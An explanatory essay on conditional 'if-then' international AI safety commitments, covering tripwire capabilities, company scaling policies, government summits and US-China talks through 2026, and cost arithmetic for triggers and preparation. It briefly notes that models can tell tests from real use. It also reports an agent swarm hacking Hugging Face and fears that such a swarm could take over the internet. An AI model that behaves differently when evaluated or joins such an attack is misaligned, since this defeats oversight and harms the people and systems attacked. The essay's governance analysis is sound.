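# Conditional international AI safety commitments and the politics of paying for preparation in advance

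## What a conditional commitment is and why it is proposed for AI

A conditional commitment is a promise to act only if a stated condition comes true. In writing on artificial intelligence (AI), it is also called an "if-then commitment" and usually concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A company or government promises that if such a model turns out to have a dangerous ability, it will hold the model back until certain safeguards are in place. Researchers developed the idea for AI companies in 2023. Proposals for states followed, because governments disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and a government that doubts the danger has little reason to accept limits that take effect on signing.

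### The form of the promise

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, set out its form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank. An AI developer names a dangerous capability, X, and the safeguards, Y, that a model with X would need. If a model turns out to have X before Y is ready, the developer delays deployment, further development or both.

Karnofsky's example concerns weapons of mass destruction. Few people have the expertise to make a chemical or biological weapon, and very few of those would want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would remove that barrier for anyone with access to it. Karnofsky therefore proposes a tripwire capability, an ability serious enough to trigger stronger safeguards when a model reaches it. In this example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious novice so well that the novice would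 have a substantial chance (for instance, more than 10 per cent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A developer with such a model would have to offer it only in ways that reliably prevent even determined users from getting that advice. It would also have to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone with a copy could use to run the model and remove its restrictions, well enough that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that could not do this should not deploy the model or even keep it. Models without the ability would only have to be tested.

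In 2024 Karnofsky thought that the best models probably fell short of this tripwire. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) records that in 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

The observable event or test result that brings an obligation into force is called the trigger. The condition in the example is an evidence condition, because whether a model has the ability does not depend on what anyone else has promised. A reciprocity condition depends on other parties, as when a state promises to restrain its developers only if a rival state accepts the same limits. In practice, commitments mix the two kinds. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early statement of the scheme by a nonprofit that tests AI models, builds on evidence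 conditions but also recommends an escape clause, a provision that lets a party suspend or leave its obligations in stated circumstances. Under this clause, a developer may in some scenarios carry on if it judges the risk from rivals' progress unacceptable, has exhausted other ways of stopping them, and openly admits that carrying on is no longer safe. Its commitment therefore depends partly on what its rivals do. Treaties between states have long had similar clauses. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) gives the example of START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, which allowed the United States and the Soviet Union each to withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardised their supreme interests.

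The distinction between certification and verification matters more between states than inside a company. Certification means deciding whether a trigger has occurred, while verification means checking whether the parties are keeping their obligations. Inspectors might verify that a country has halted a training run without having a view on whether the halt was warranted. A sceptical state, one that thinks the claimed risk is unlikely or doubts those who assert it, has particular reason to worry about certification. If the certifiers are people who already believe in the danger, the state has handed its decision to those it chose not to believe. Nor can it simply defer to the science. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a statement by the British government's AI testing institute that current evaluations cannot give confident assurance that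 a system is safe.

The other distinction is between obligation and preparation. The obligation begins once the trigger has occurred, while preparation is the spending and institution-building that must come earlier for the promised action to work. In Karnofsky's example, the obligation is to keep the weights secure and the restrictions unbreakable. Preparation includes hiring the security staff, finding a way to make the restrictions hold, and building a test that can detect the ability.

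### The evidence dilemma

Conditional commitments are usually proposed, instead of rules that apply at once, because of what the safety report by Bengio and colleagues calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave its society exposed. The report is part of a series that governments requested after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describes the risk of waiting more starkly, saying that after a sudden leap in capabilities, waiting could "make mitigation impossible".

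Evidence about AI risks emerges slowly for several reasons. Tests before release predict behaviour in real use poorly, and models can increasingly distinguish a test from ordinary use. Developers withhold much of what they know about training data and internal results, and the leading ones have stronger models in house than the public can examine. The best systems also improve from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. Most governments are at a further disadvantage because developers in the United States and China made nearly nine in ten of the notable models of 2024, according to a count that Bengio and colleagues reproduce. For many governments, a warning about the newest model is therefore an unverified risk claim, meaning a statement that AI is or will be dangerous which the state asked to act on it cannot check for itself.

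A government that will do nothing until it has "enough" evidence may also do nothing to produce any, and there are always more questions to ask, so waiting is not a neutral choice. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites research into global warming and the ozone hole, where scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and their predictions prompted people to look for it. This is a strong argument for rules that generate information, such as compulsory incident reports, but a weaker one for costly restrictions, because some predicted damage never appears.

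A conditional commitment is an attempt to get round the dilemma by settling in advance what will count as evidence and what will follow from it. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* mentions such triggers among the measures that may reduce the dilemma, along with requiring developers to supply evidence of safety before they release a model. A trigger lets development continue unless someone shows a danger, whereas the second measure delays release until someone shows that the model is safe. Sceptical states will generally find triggers easier to accept, but anyone who thinks the tests are poor will prefer to put the burden of proof on developers.

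### From company policies to proposals for states

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind on 19 September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company said that perhaps the policy's most notable feature was its commitment to pause the scaling of new models, or delay their deployment, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, published a general case for such policies. METR said that a good policy names the abilities that would make it unsafe to continue, the protections needed to contain them, the tests that would give early warning, and what the developer will do if a model passes the limit before the protections are ready. A good policy also lets outsiders check that the developer is following it. METR hoped that such policies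 would give the world practice for broader rules based on tests, and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation. It listed treaties and conditional sanctions among the possible means of international enforcement.

Eleven other companies followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. The policies have since changed a good deal. Anthropic (2026) rewrote its own in February 2026, separating the safeguards it would pursue whatever others did from those it thought the whole industry would have to adopt.

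*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a short paper by 25 researchers, including several leading Chinese computer scientists, extended the idea of conditional commitments from companies to governments. It circulated from October 2023 and appeared in *Science* in May 2024. The researchers wanted companies to publish detailed if-then commitments promptly, as a bridge until regulation was complete. For governments, they recommended policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones". Strict requirements would take effect if AI advanced rapidly and would relax if progress slowed. The slowdown provision is a relaxation condition, meaning one that loosens or ends a restriction already in force. They thought the approach was politically feasible despite disagreement about how soon powerful AI would arrive.

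Proposals for agreements between states soon used the same approach. In September 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Venice as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* recommends emergency preparedness agreements, under which national AI safety authorities would commit to registering models, reporting incidents, setting tripwires and drawing up contingency plans. The following year, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which developers would face close oversight if they trained a model with more than a set amount of computation. An international network of public AI safety institutes could pause their work if audits found the risks unacceptable.

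Some supporters of an international agreement do not want a conditional one. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) reported that in September 2025 more than 200 public figures called for agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. Such a red line can be a flat prohibition that applies whether or not anyone has built what it forbids.

### Why people who disagree might sign the same promise

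Karnofsky argues that the conditional form could be an appealing compromise. Suppose one person expects AI models to be able to guide a novice to a weapon of mass destruction very soon, and another expects this in the distant future, if ever. They will disagree about whether AI is dangerous now, but they may well agree that a developer whose model has this ability ought to lock it down. Both can sign a conditional commitment without changing their forecasts, the first expecting important safeguards soon and the second expecting to pay for little more than some tests. For the second person, the safeguards have a small expected cost because they will probably never have to be installed. METR made much the same case in 2023 for a gap at least as wide, between people who sought a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry and wanted more advanced systems built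 in order to understand the threats.

The argument seems right, but it requires more agreement than first appears. Both people must accept that X would justify Y if it happened. Karnofsky concedes that some people never will, because they think the effects of innovation are too unpredictable for anyone to weigh costs and benefits in advance. Both must also trust the test for X. METR's version works only if the evaluations are accurate enough, and Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever be able to rule out completely that a model has a tripwire capability. People who think the danger is huge and close may therefore find any such scheme too lax. Anthropic has since reported a "zone of ambiguity" around its own thresholds, where the evidence does not support a strong case that the risk is low or that it is high.

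Karnofsky wrote mainly about developers and their regulators, and said international coordination would probably become necessary later. Applying the argument to states adds complications. A government that signs a treaty gives foreign governments a claim on its conduct. It has to consider who will certify that the trigger has been met and whether its rivals will comply, as well as how likely the danger is. The compromise may still work between states, but its plausibility between two individuals is not enough to show that it would.

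### Preparation before anyone knows who was right

If the compromise works and both sides sign, they still have to decide what to spend this year, and their forecasts matter again in that decision.

Much of what the promise requires cannot be put in place on the day the trigger occurs. Security that protects model weights against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from national security agencies, according to a RAND study cited by Anthropic. In the *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues want governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, halt it in response to worrying abilities, and demand security that can withstand state-level hackers. The institutions responsible would need far more money and talent than almost any current plan provides, and the researchers want governments to start building these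 capacities now.

If preparation takes longer than the time between the trigger and the harm it warns of, it has to begin before the trigger, by at least the difference. For example, if an inspectorate takes three years to build and the harm could follow the trigger by six months, work has to start at least two and a half years before the agreed evidence exists. Setting the trigger earlier helps somewhat, and Karnofsky suggests such a buffer, with safeguards coming into force when tests show that the dangerous ability is near. But an earlier trigger is more likely to impose costs for a danger that never arrives, which makes the promise less attractive to doubters, and someone still has to pay for the tests.

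In Karnofsky's roadmap for preparation, a company that expects the tripwire capability in N years gives its teams the resources to be ready by then. This works for a single organisation with a single forecast. Two governments that signed because they could leave N open have no common date to plan towards, and the one that thinks the capability will never come has no date at all. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises Karnofsky as arguing that if-then commitments allow preparation without agreement on whether the risks are imminent. In the passage on that disagreement, however, Karnofsky claims only that *adopting* the commitments does not require such agreement, and a state can adopt a commitment without preparing for it.

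Bengio and colleagues, who want preparation to start now, write in *Science* that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". They may be right, but the comparison depends on how likely and how large the harm is. Sceptical states dispute this, and the short paper does not attempt the calculation. The Venice scientists wanted states to agree on preparatory measures "regardless of their development timescale", in the words of Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Under that approach, states that doubt the risk would have to pay for preparation as early as states that are convinced of it.

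Some preparation is useful even if the trigger never occurs. Strong security for model weights protects against many threats, as Karnofsky points out, and a government could want it for counter-espionage or commercial reasons without believing that AI will cause a catastrophe. It is harder to secure preparation that is useful only if the trigger occurs, such as a trained body of inspectors with the legal power to stop a training run. Unless the agreement separately requires that spending, a sceptical state can sign, hire no inspectors, and still be in compliance until the trigger occurs.

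## What governments have said and agreed about AI risk since 2023

The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have not yet signed an agreement on AI risk that contains a trigger. Since 2023 they and other governments have mostly signed declarations, and several have explained publicly why they would go no further. Their explanations show the obstacles a conditional commitment would face, or at least those that governments will admit to.

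### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. They acknowledged that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to study the danger together. The declaration set no limits that a signatory could break. Most governments were absent from the summit because Britain had invited only a small group.

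The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closest to a conditional commitment between states. Sixteen companies promised to publish thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In a parallel statement, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union promised to identify for themselves the point at which a frontier model would pose severe risks without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the following summit. China took part but did not sign. Both promises were voluntary, and the declaration from the Paris summit in February 2025 contained no thresholds.

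By then the organisers had dropped "safety" from the summit's name, and the declaration dealt mainly with making AI inclusive and sustainable. About sixty countries signed it, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and warned against heavy regulation. The British government, by contrast, complained that the text gave too little practical clarity about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. A refusal to sign is therefore weak evidence that a government is sceptical about AI risk.

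In New Delhi in February 2026, more than eighty countries, this time including both the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on spreading the benefits of AI. Its initiatives were voluntary. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. The administration evidently saw no conflict between that position and the declaration, which suggests that the declaration required little.

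In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI without prescribing policy, and an annual dialogue in which governments discuss how to govern AI. Neither can make binding rules. The Assembly adopted the resolution creating them without a vote, but when it appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

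None of these texts obliges a government to spend money on preparation, but some governments have done so anyway. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States announced institutes to test advanced models, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and others followed. They had no treaty and had not agreed on how likely a catastrophe was, though most of them already took the risk seriously.

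### The positions of China, Europe and India

China has accepted the language of risk more readily than the United States has. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control and for respect for national sovereignty. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. Chinese officials have kept to this position since. On 28 September 2026 the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the UN should have the central role in AI governance and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). In November another spokesperson, Mao Ning, was asked about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, and answered that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological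 lines or form closed circles around it (Yicai, *各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子*, 2026).

These statements leave room for safety rules, but little for rules that would preserve the American lead. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Chinese officials profess concern about AI safety but oppose rules that might stop China from closing the gap. In its official texts, China expresses little doubt that AI is dangerous but considerable distrust of those who say so.

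The European Union has gone furthest in law. Under its AI Act, a developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 computing operations must evaluate the model, reduce any risks that could spread across society, and report serious incidents, unless it can show that the model does not warrant these extra duties. The duties began to apply in August 2025. Their trigger is the size of the training run, which is only a rough guide to whether a model is dangerous. The Act covers any company that puts a model on the European market, so the Union did not need to persuade a sceptical state to sign.

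The EU's AI Act does not cover military, defence or national security uses. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024, and its parties may also leave out national security activities. Governments have been willing to regulate companies but have avoided regulating their own armed forces and intelligence services.

India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 state a preference for "innovation over restraint" and call for risk assessment based on evidence of actual harm in India. The guidelines do not reject safety rules, and their position is close to the one conditional commitments are meant for, that of a government willing to act on evidence but not on forecasts. But evidence of actual harm may come too late for the largest risks, and a tripwire capability is supposed to reveal the danger before anyone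 is harmed.

### September 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no result. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Lim and Kok, Xi and Donald Trump discussed an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, but did not formalise it.

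In July 2026 a swarm of about 700 agents running on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cited the attack in an essay calling for slower development. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that slowing down would be worthwhile and asked for the government's help with international coordination.

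Trump answered on 14 September in a series of social media posts. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and suggested that the people who wanted guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he considers another hoax. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He also alleged a conspiracy against AI and data centres, and said "the only one that is happy about it is China".

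That last remark describes a real policy. Trump boasted in the same posts that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. So he objected to rules that would constrain the companies, and perhaps his own discretion, in advance, rather than to government control of AI as such.

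Six days later his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how this would work. The United States kept its export controls on advanced chips out of the talks, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

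The timing was poor, because on 8 September three American agencies had accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the output of someone else's. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about it. China called the accusation groundless. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, nevertheless told Lim and Kok that an alert system was feasible, because the two governments would only have to acknowledge that they shared some vulnerabilities and would not have to trust each other first.

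Trump then lowered expectations for his summit with Xi in Washington. On 24 September he said that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", and he claimed that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). At the White House that day, however, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

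When the summit ended, the US and China announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official texts, which are almost identical, side by side. The Americans write "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese write "AI". The Americans expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese "in November 2026". The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), though some experts thought working groups and crisis channels could keep later problems from escalating.

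Neither announcement defined an incident, set a deadline for reporting one, or committed either government to do anything after an alert. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model and Beijing warned Washington at once, the channel would have worked as intended, but nobody would be obliged to stop anything. The warning also might not get through. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, officials in Washington could not reach their Chinese counterparts. They also point out that the arrangement leaves out private companies, which would usually be the first to know of an incident.

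In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for emergencies, without promising to act in one. The usual worry about conditional commitments is the opposite, that states will accept the obligation and skip the preparation. Trump agreed to the channel less than two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, which is some evidence that governments will accept preparation without believing the forecasts, provided it is cheap. But a telephone line and a few officials cost almost nothing compared with an inspectorate or the security needed to keep state hackers away from model weights, so the agreement is little evidence of who would pay for those.

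### What happened in November

The September announcement left nearly all the difficult questions to the next round. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, drew on conversations with people close to the talks. Someone involved on the Chinese side blamed a lack of time and said the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The commentary lists the questions they would have to settle, which are nearly the same ones that must be answered to define a trigger for a conditional commitment: what counts as a major risk, what model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, which incidents a government must report and how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to report.

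There was little public sign of preparation for the dialogue. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the department responsible, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders' upcoming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. The plan included no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements still did not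 make clear what would justify an alert, who would staff the channel or what would follow.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether the dialogue also held its promised round. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the dialogue, the channel or any threshold, and neither government seems to have announced a separate session. Officials may have met privately, however, and the leaders' own conversation could be counted as the round. In Xinhua's account, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and repeated that AI must always remain under human control.

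Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation meant to suppress the technology.

Bessent reported the most definite result on 20 November, when he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he presented this as separate from the competition between the two countries and as one of the main achievements of the trip. If his account is right, the agreement goes well beyond what Biden and Xi agreed on nuclear weapons. But the Chinese version mentions human control only in general terms, and neither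 side has described how it would check what the other's armed forces do.

The agreement on military decisions applies from the start, with no trigger. Such a rule may be easier to reach when both governments already want what it requires, because they don't have to argue about evidence. Neither the United States nor China has an obvious interest in losing control of its weapons. A rule that required either country to hold back a valuable model would probably be harder to agree on.

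### Why governments refuse, and whether evidence would change it

Public statements are an imperfect guide to motives. Trump published the hoax posts shortly before the midterm elections, when AI was becoming a political liability, and on a morning when the prospect of slower building had pushed down stocks. In nine weeks he went from dismissing the danger to favouring minimum guardrails, without citing any new evidence. Chinese officials lose nothing by praising human control in general terms.

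A government's actions are better evidence of its beliefs when they go against some of its own interests. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, although such controls reduce American companies' sales and the timing risked souring the summit. That fits a fear of losing a race rather better than it fits simple disbelief in AI risk. Bessent also said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, which an administration that thought all AI risk imaginary would be unlikely to say.

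Governments have repeatedly given five reasons for refusing binding limits: they doubt the risk, distrust those who assert it, fear losing a race, want to protect their sovereignty, and cannot check whether a rival is complying. Making limits conditional on evidence would address some of these concerns much better than others.

Conditional commitments work best with governments that sincerely doubt the danger. If Trump is right that AI will never threaten humanity, a promise to act on proof of such a threat should require little of the United States beyond the tests. India, which wants to see evidence of harm, could accept such a promise without changing its principles. Still, a government that thinks the probability is practically zero sees almost no benefit in signing, and signing would concede that the danger is worth planning for. Other states might have to offer it something in return.

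Amodei treated the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to slow down, while Trump dismissed the alarm two months after the attack. People who disagree about a danger are also likely to disagree about what counts as evidence of it. That is a good reason to define the trigger before the event, but a reluctant party may still accept the definition and then deny that the event has met it.

Distrust of the people who warn about AI risk is harder to deal with, because someone also has to produce and judge the evidence. The companies that build the best models know the most about them, but Trump suspects the motives of executives who ask for regulation. China has reason to suspect American certifiers, since an unfavourable finding could hold back Chinese firms. China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, but the United States voted against the members of the UN panel and rejects any UN role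 in the matter. The United States is a founding member of the network of national testing institutes formed in 2024, which China has not joined. An evidence condition would help overcome this distrust only if the two countries could agree on who judges the evidence. Both might accept joint tests by experts from the two countries, and the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could be a modest start.

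Evidence that AI is dangerous could strengthen the fear of losing a race. Suppose a test shows that an American model can break into computer networks better than any human team. An evidence condition might require the developer to hold the model back, but the same result would make the model more valuable to the American government, which would not want China to get such a model first. Convincing a government that the risk is real does not remove this fear. Amodei is thoroughly convinced of the risk, yet he warned in the same essay of "grave danger" to America and everyone else if China took the lead. A reciprocity condition addresses the problem more directly, since each state would have to stop only if the other did.

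A test showing that nobody can control the model might instead weaken the motive to race, because a government gains little by being first to build a system it cannot control. Bessent's remark that keeping humans in military decisions had nothing to do with competition is only weak support for this, since a government could believe that its own engineers would solve the problem in time and that its rival's would not.

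A conditional commitment partly answers the sovereignty objection, because it leaves a government free until the trigger occurs. But someone has to test the models before then, and foreign inspectors in an American or Chinese laboratory would be an intrusion from the first day. Letting each state certify its own models would remove most of that intrusion, but other states would have to trust its results. A deeper difficulty is that Trump, who claims that a strong president is guardrail enough, wants to decide when the time comes, whereas a conditional commitment is meant to settle the decision beforehand. An escape clause would give him back some of that freedom but make the promise less reliable to everyone else.

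For conditional agreements in particular, the worst obstacle may be that states cannot check on their rivals. Under a flat limit, each state needs to know whether the other is complying. If the limit depends on evidence, each also needs to know whether the other has already met the trigger. The first to find out will normally be a laboratory testing an unreleased model, and its government could conceal the result or discourage developers from running the test at all. How much of this inspectors or technical monitoring could detect depends on how verification is designed. The distillation dispute, in which Washington alleges a covert campaign and Beijing denies there was one, suggests how little the two governments now trust each other. The Chinese commentary on the November agenda rightly raised the question of what should happen to a government that fails to report an incident, and neither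 Washington nor Beijing has published an answer.

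## Theory: when a sceptical state will sign and when it will pay

A government that doubts the danger can reasonably promise to hold back a valuable model but refuse to pay for preparation before there is evidence of that danger, as simple arithmetic shows.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two states are considering a duty to hold back a certain kind of AI model. Complying costs each state C = 100. If the danger is real and both states comply, each avoids harm of H = 500, but if either fails to comply, neither is protected. If the danger is not real, the duty achieves nothing. A believing state puts the probability that the danger is real, p, at 40 per cent, and a sceptical state puts it at 2 per cent.

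If the duty applies from the day of signing, each state pays 100 for certain and expects to avoid harm of p × 500. The duty is then worth pH − C, which is +100 to the believer and −90 to the sceptic. The sceptic refuses to sign, and would do so until its estimate of p reached C/H, or 20 per cent.

If the duty applies only once an agreed trigger has shown that the danger is real, a state pays the 100 only when it would otherwise suffer the 500. The promise is worth p(H − C), or +160 to the believer and +8 to the sceptic, so both sign. Because p multiplies the whole expression, a lower p makes the promise worth less, but any state with p above zero still gains from signing as long as H is larger than C.

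This is the arithmetic behind Karnofsky's compromise. The two forecasts can differ by any amount, provided both states put H above C. A government that expected to lose a race by holding back its best model might put C at 600, in which case no evidence condition would persuade it.

Suppose the duty works only if each state spends K = 15 on preparation now. The promise is then worth p(H − C) − K, which is +145 for the believer and −7 for the sceptic.

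| What the state agrees to | Value | Believing state (p = 40%) | Sceptical state (p = 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act from the day of signing | pH − C | +100 | −90 |
| Act only if the trigger occurs | p(H − C) | +160 | +8 |
| Prepare now, and act if the trigger occurs | p(H − C) − K | +145 | −7 |

The forecast matters again because a state will prepare only if its p is above K/(H − C), which here is 3.75 per cent. That is still far below the 23 per cent that a state would need before it accepted an unconditional duty with the same preparation. Governments whose estimates lie between those two figures would therefore reject the unconditional duty but would both sign the conditional one and pay for the preparation. Only governments with estimates below 3.75 per cent would not prepare.

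Those governments can also sign and not prepare. If the trigger then occurs, an unprepared state either breaks its promise or pays 100 to carry out a duty that no longer works, which is an expected loss of 2 at the sceptic's odds. Signing without preparing is therefore worth between −2 and 0 to the sceptic. A diplomatic benefit of 3 from appearing cooperative would make it better than refusing, but would not make preparation worthwhile. Neither state is protected unless both are ready, so if the believer trusted the signature and spent its own 15, it would be worse off than if the sceptic had openly refused.

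### Cost transfers and staged triggers

The believer could pay part of the sceptic's cost. If it contributes a little over 7 of the sceptic's 15, the sceptic gains slightly, and the believer still keeps nearly 138 of its 145. In general, the contribution has to exceed K − p(H − C). For a government that puts the danger at one in a thousand, this threshold is 14.6, almost the entire cost, but the believer in this example could still easily afford it.

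Giving the sceptic cash in advance would be a mistake, however, because it would do better by keeping the 7 and preparing nothing than by spending the money as intended. The believer would have to pay on completion or supply the preparation itself, for instance by training inspectors. Supplying it is awkward between rivals. If the United States helped China secure its model weights, for example, each government would learn a good deal about the other's defences.

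Staging the cost avoids payments between states. Suppose each state spends 5 now and the other 10 only after an earlier, weaker trigger. The sceptic thinks this trigger is 4 per cent likely, which includes every case in which the real danger follows. The sceptic's value is 8 − 5 − (0.04 × 10) = +2.6, so it signs and pays the first instalment. The believer loses nothing, because even if the early trigger is certain to occur, it spends the same 15 as before.

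Staging works only while the sceptic thinks the early trigger is fairly unlikely. With these instalments, the value to the sceptic falls to zero when it puts the chance of the early trigger at 30 per cent. Staging also cannot postpone everything. At 4 per cent, the sceptic would pay at most about 7.7 in advance, roughly half the total.

The example makes several assumptions, most of them generous. It assumes that both states are certain to comply. If the sceptic thought its rival only 50 per cent likely to comply, and expected to bear the cost of its own duty regardless, the break-even probability would rise from 3.75 to 10 per cent. The example also ignores discounting, although preparation costs money today and the benefit may be years away. If the danger were ten years off and the discount rate were 5 per cent a year, the break-even probability would be about 6 per cent. The trigger is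 assumed to be perfectly reliable, whereas real tests give false alarms and miss real dangers. Finally, the example assumes that both states care only about average outcomes. A government especially averse to catastrophe would pay more than calculated here.

### How early the trigger has to come

Preparation that waits for a trigger must be finished within the lead time, L, between the trigger and the harm. The parties need time D to certify the trigger and decide what to do, and then time P to finish preparing, so the agreement works only if L ≥ D + P.

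If the trigger is a test score, this condition determines how far below the dangerous level the score must be. Suppose the measured ability doubles every T months. An ability at 1/m of the dangerous level will reach it after T × log₂(m) months. Setting that time equal to D + P gives m = 2^((D + P)/T).

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on public models, gives a recent figure for T. It measures the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. On largely software tasks, this "time horizon" is doubling about every 3.6 months. If preparation takes 24 months and the decision takes none, the time horizon doubles 6.7 times before preparation is complete, so the trigger must be set at about 1/100 of the dangerous level. If the parties also argue for six months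 about whether the trigger has occurred, it must be set at about 1/320.

Public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours. If the danger began at tasks of 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work, a state that needed 24 months to prepare would have to start now.

That calculation is only an illustration, partly because nobody knows at what task length a model becomes dangerous, or whether task length is the right thing to measure. A model could become able to help a novice make a biological weapon without much change in the length of the software tasks it can complete.

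The scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but get steadily harder outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, but their result is a reason not to assume that the next hundredfold increase will take as long as the last one.

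Small errors in the doubling time matter a great deal because the formula compounds them. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over 24 months, that raises the required distance from about 100 times to nearly 300. The trend looks more stable in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), where the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. However, the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to more than four months of warning at the current pace.

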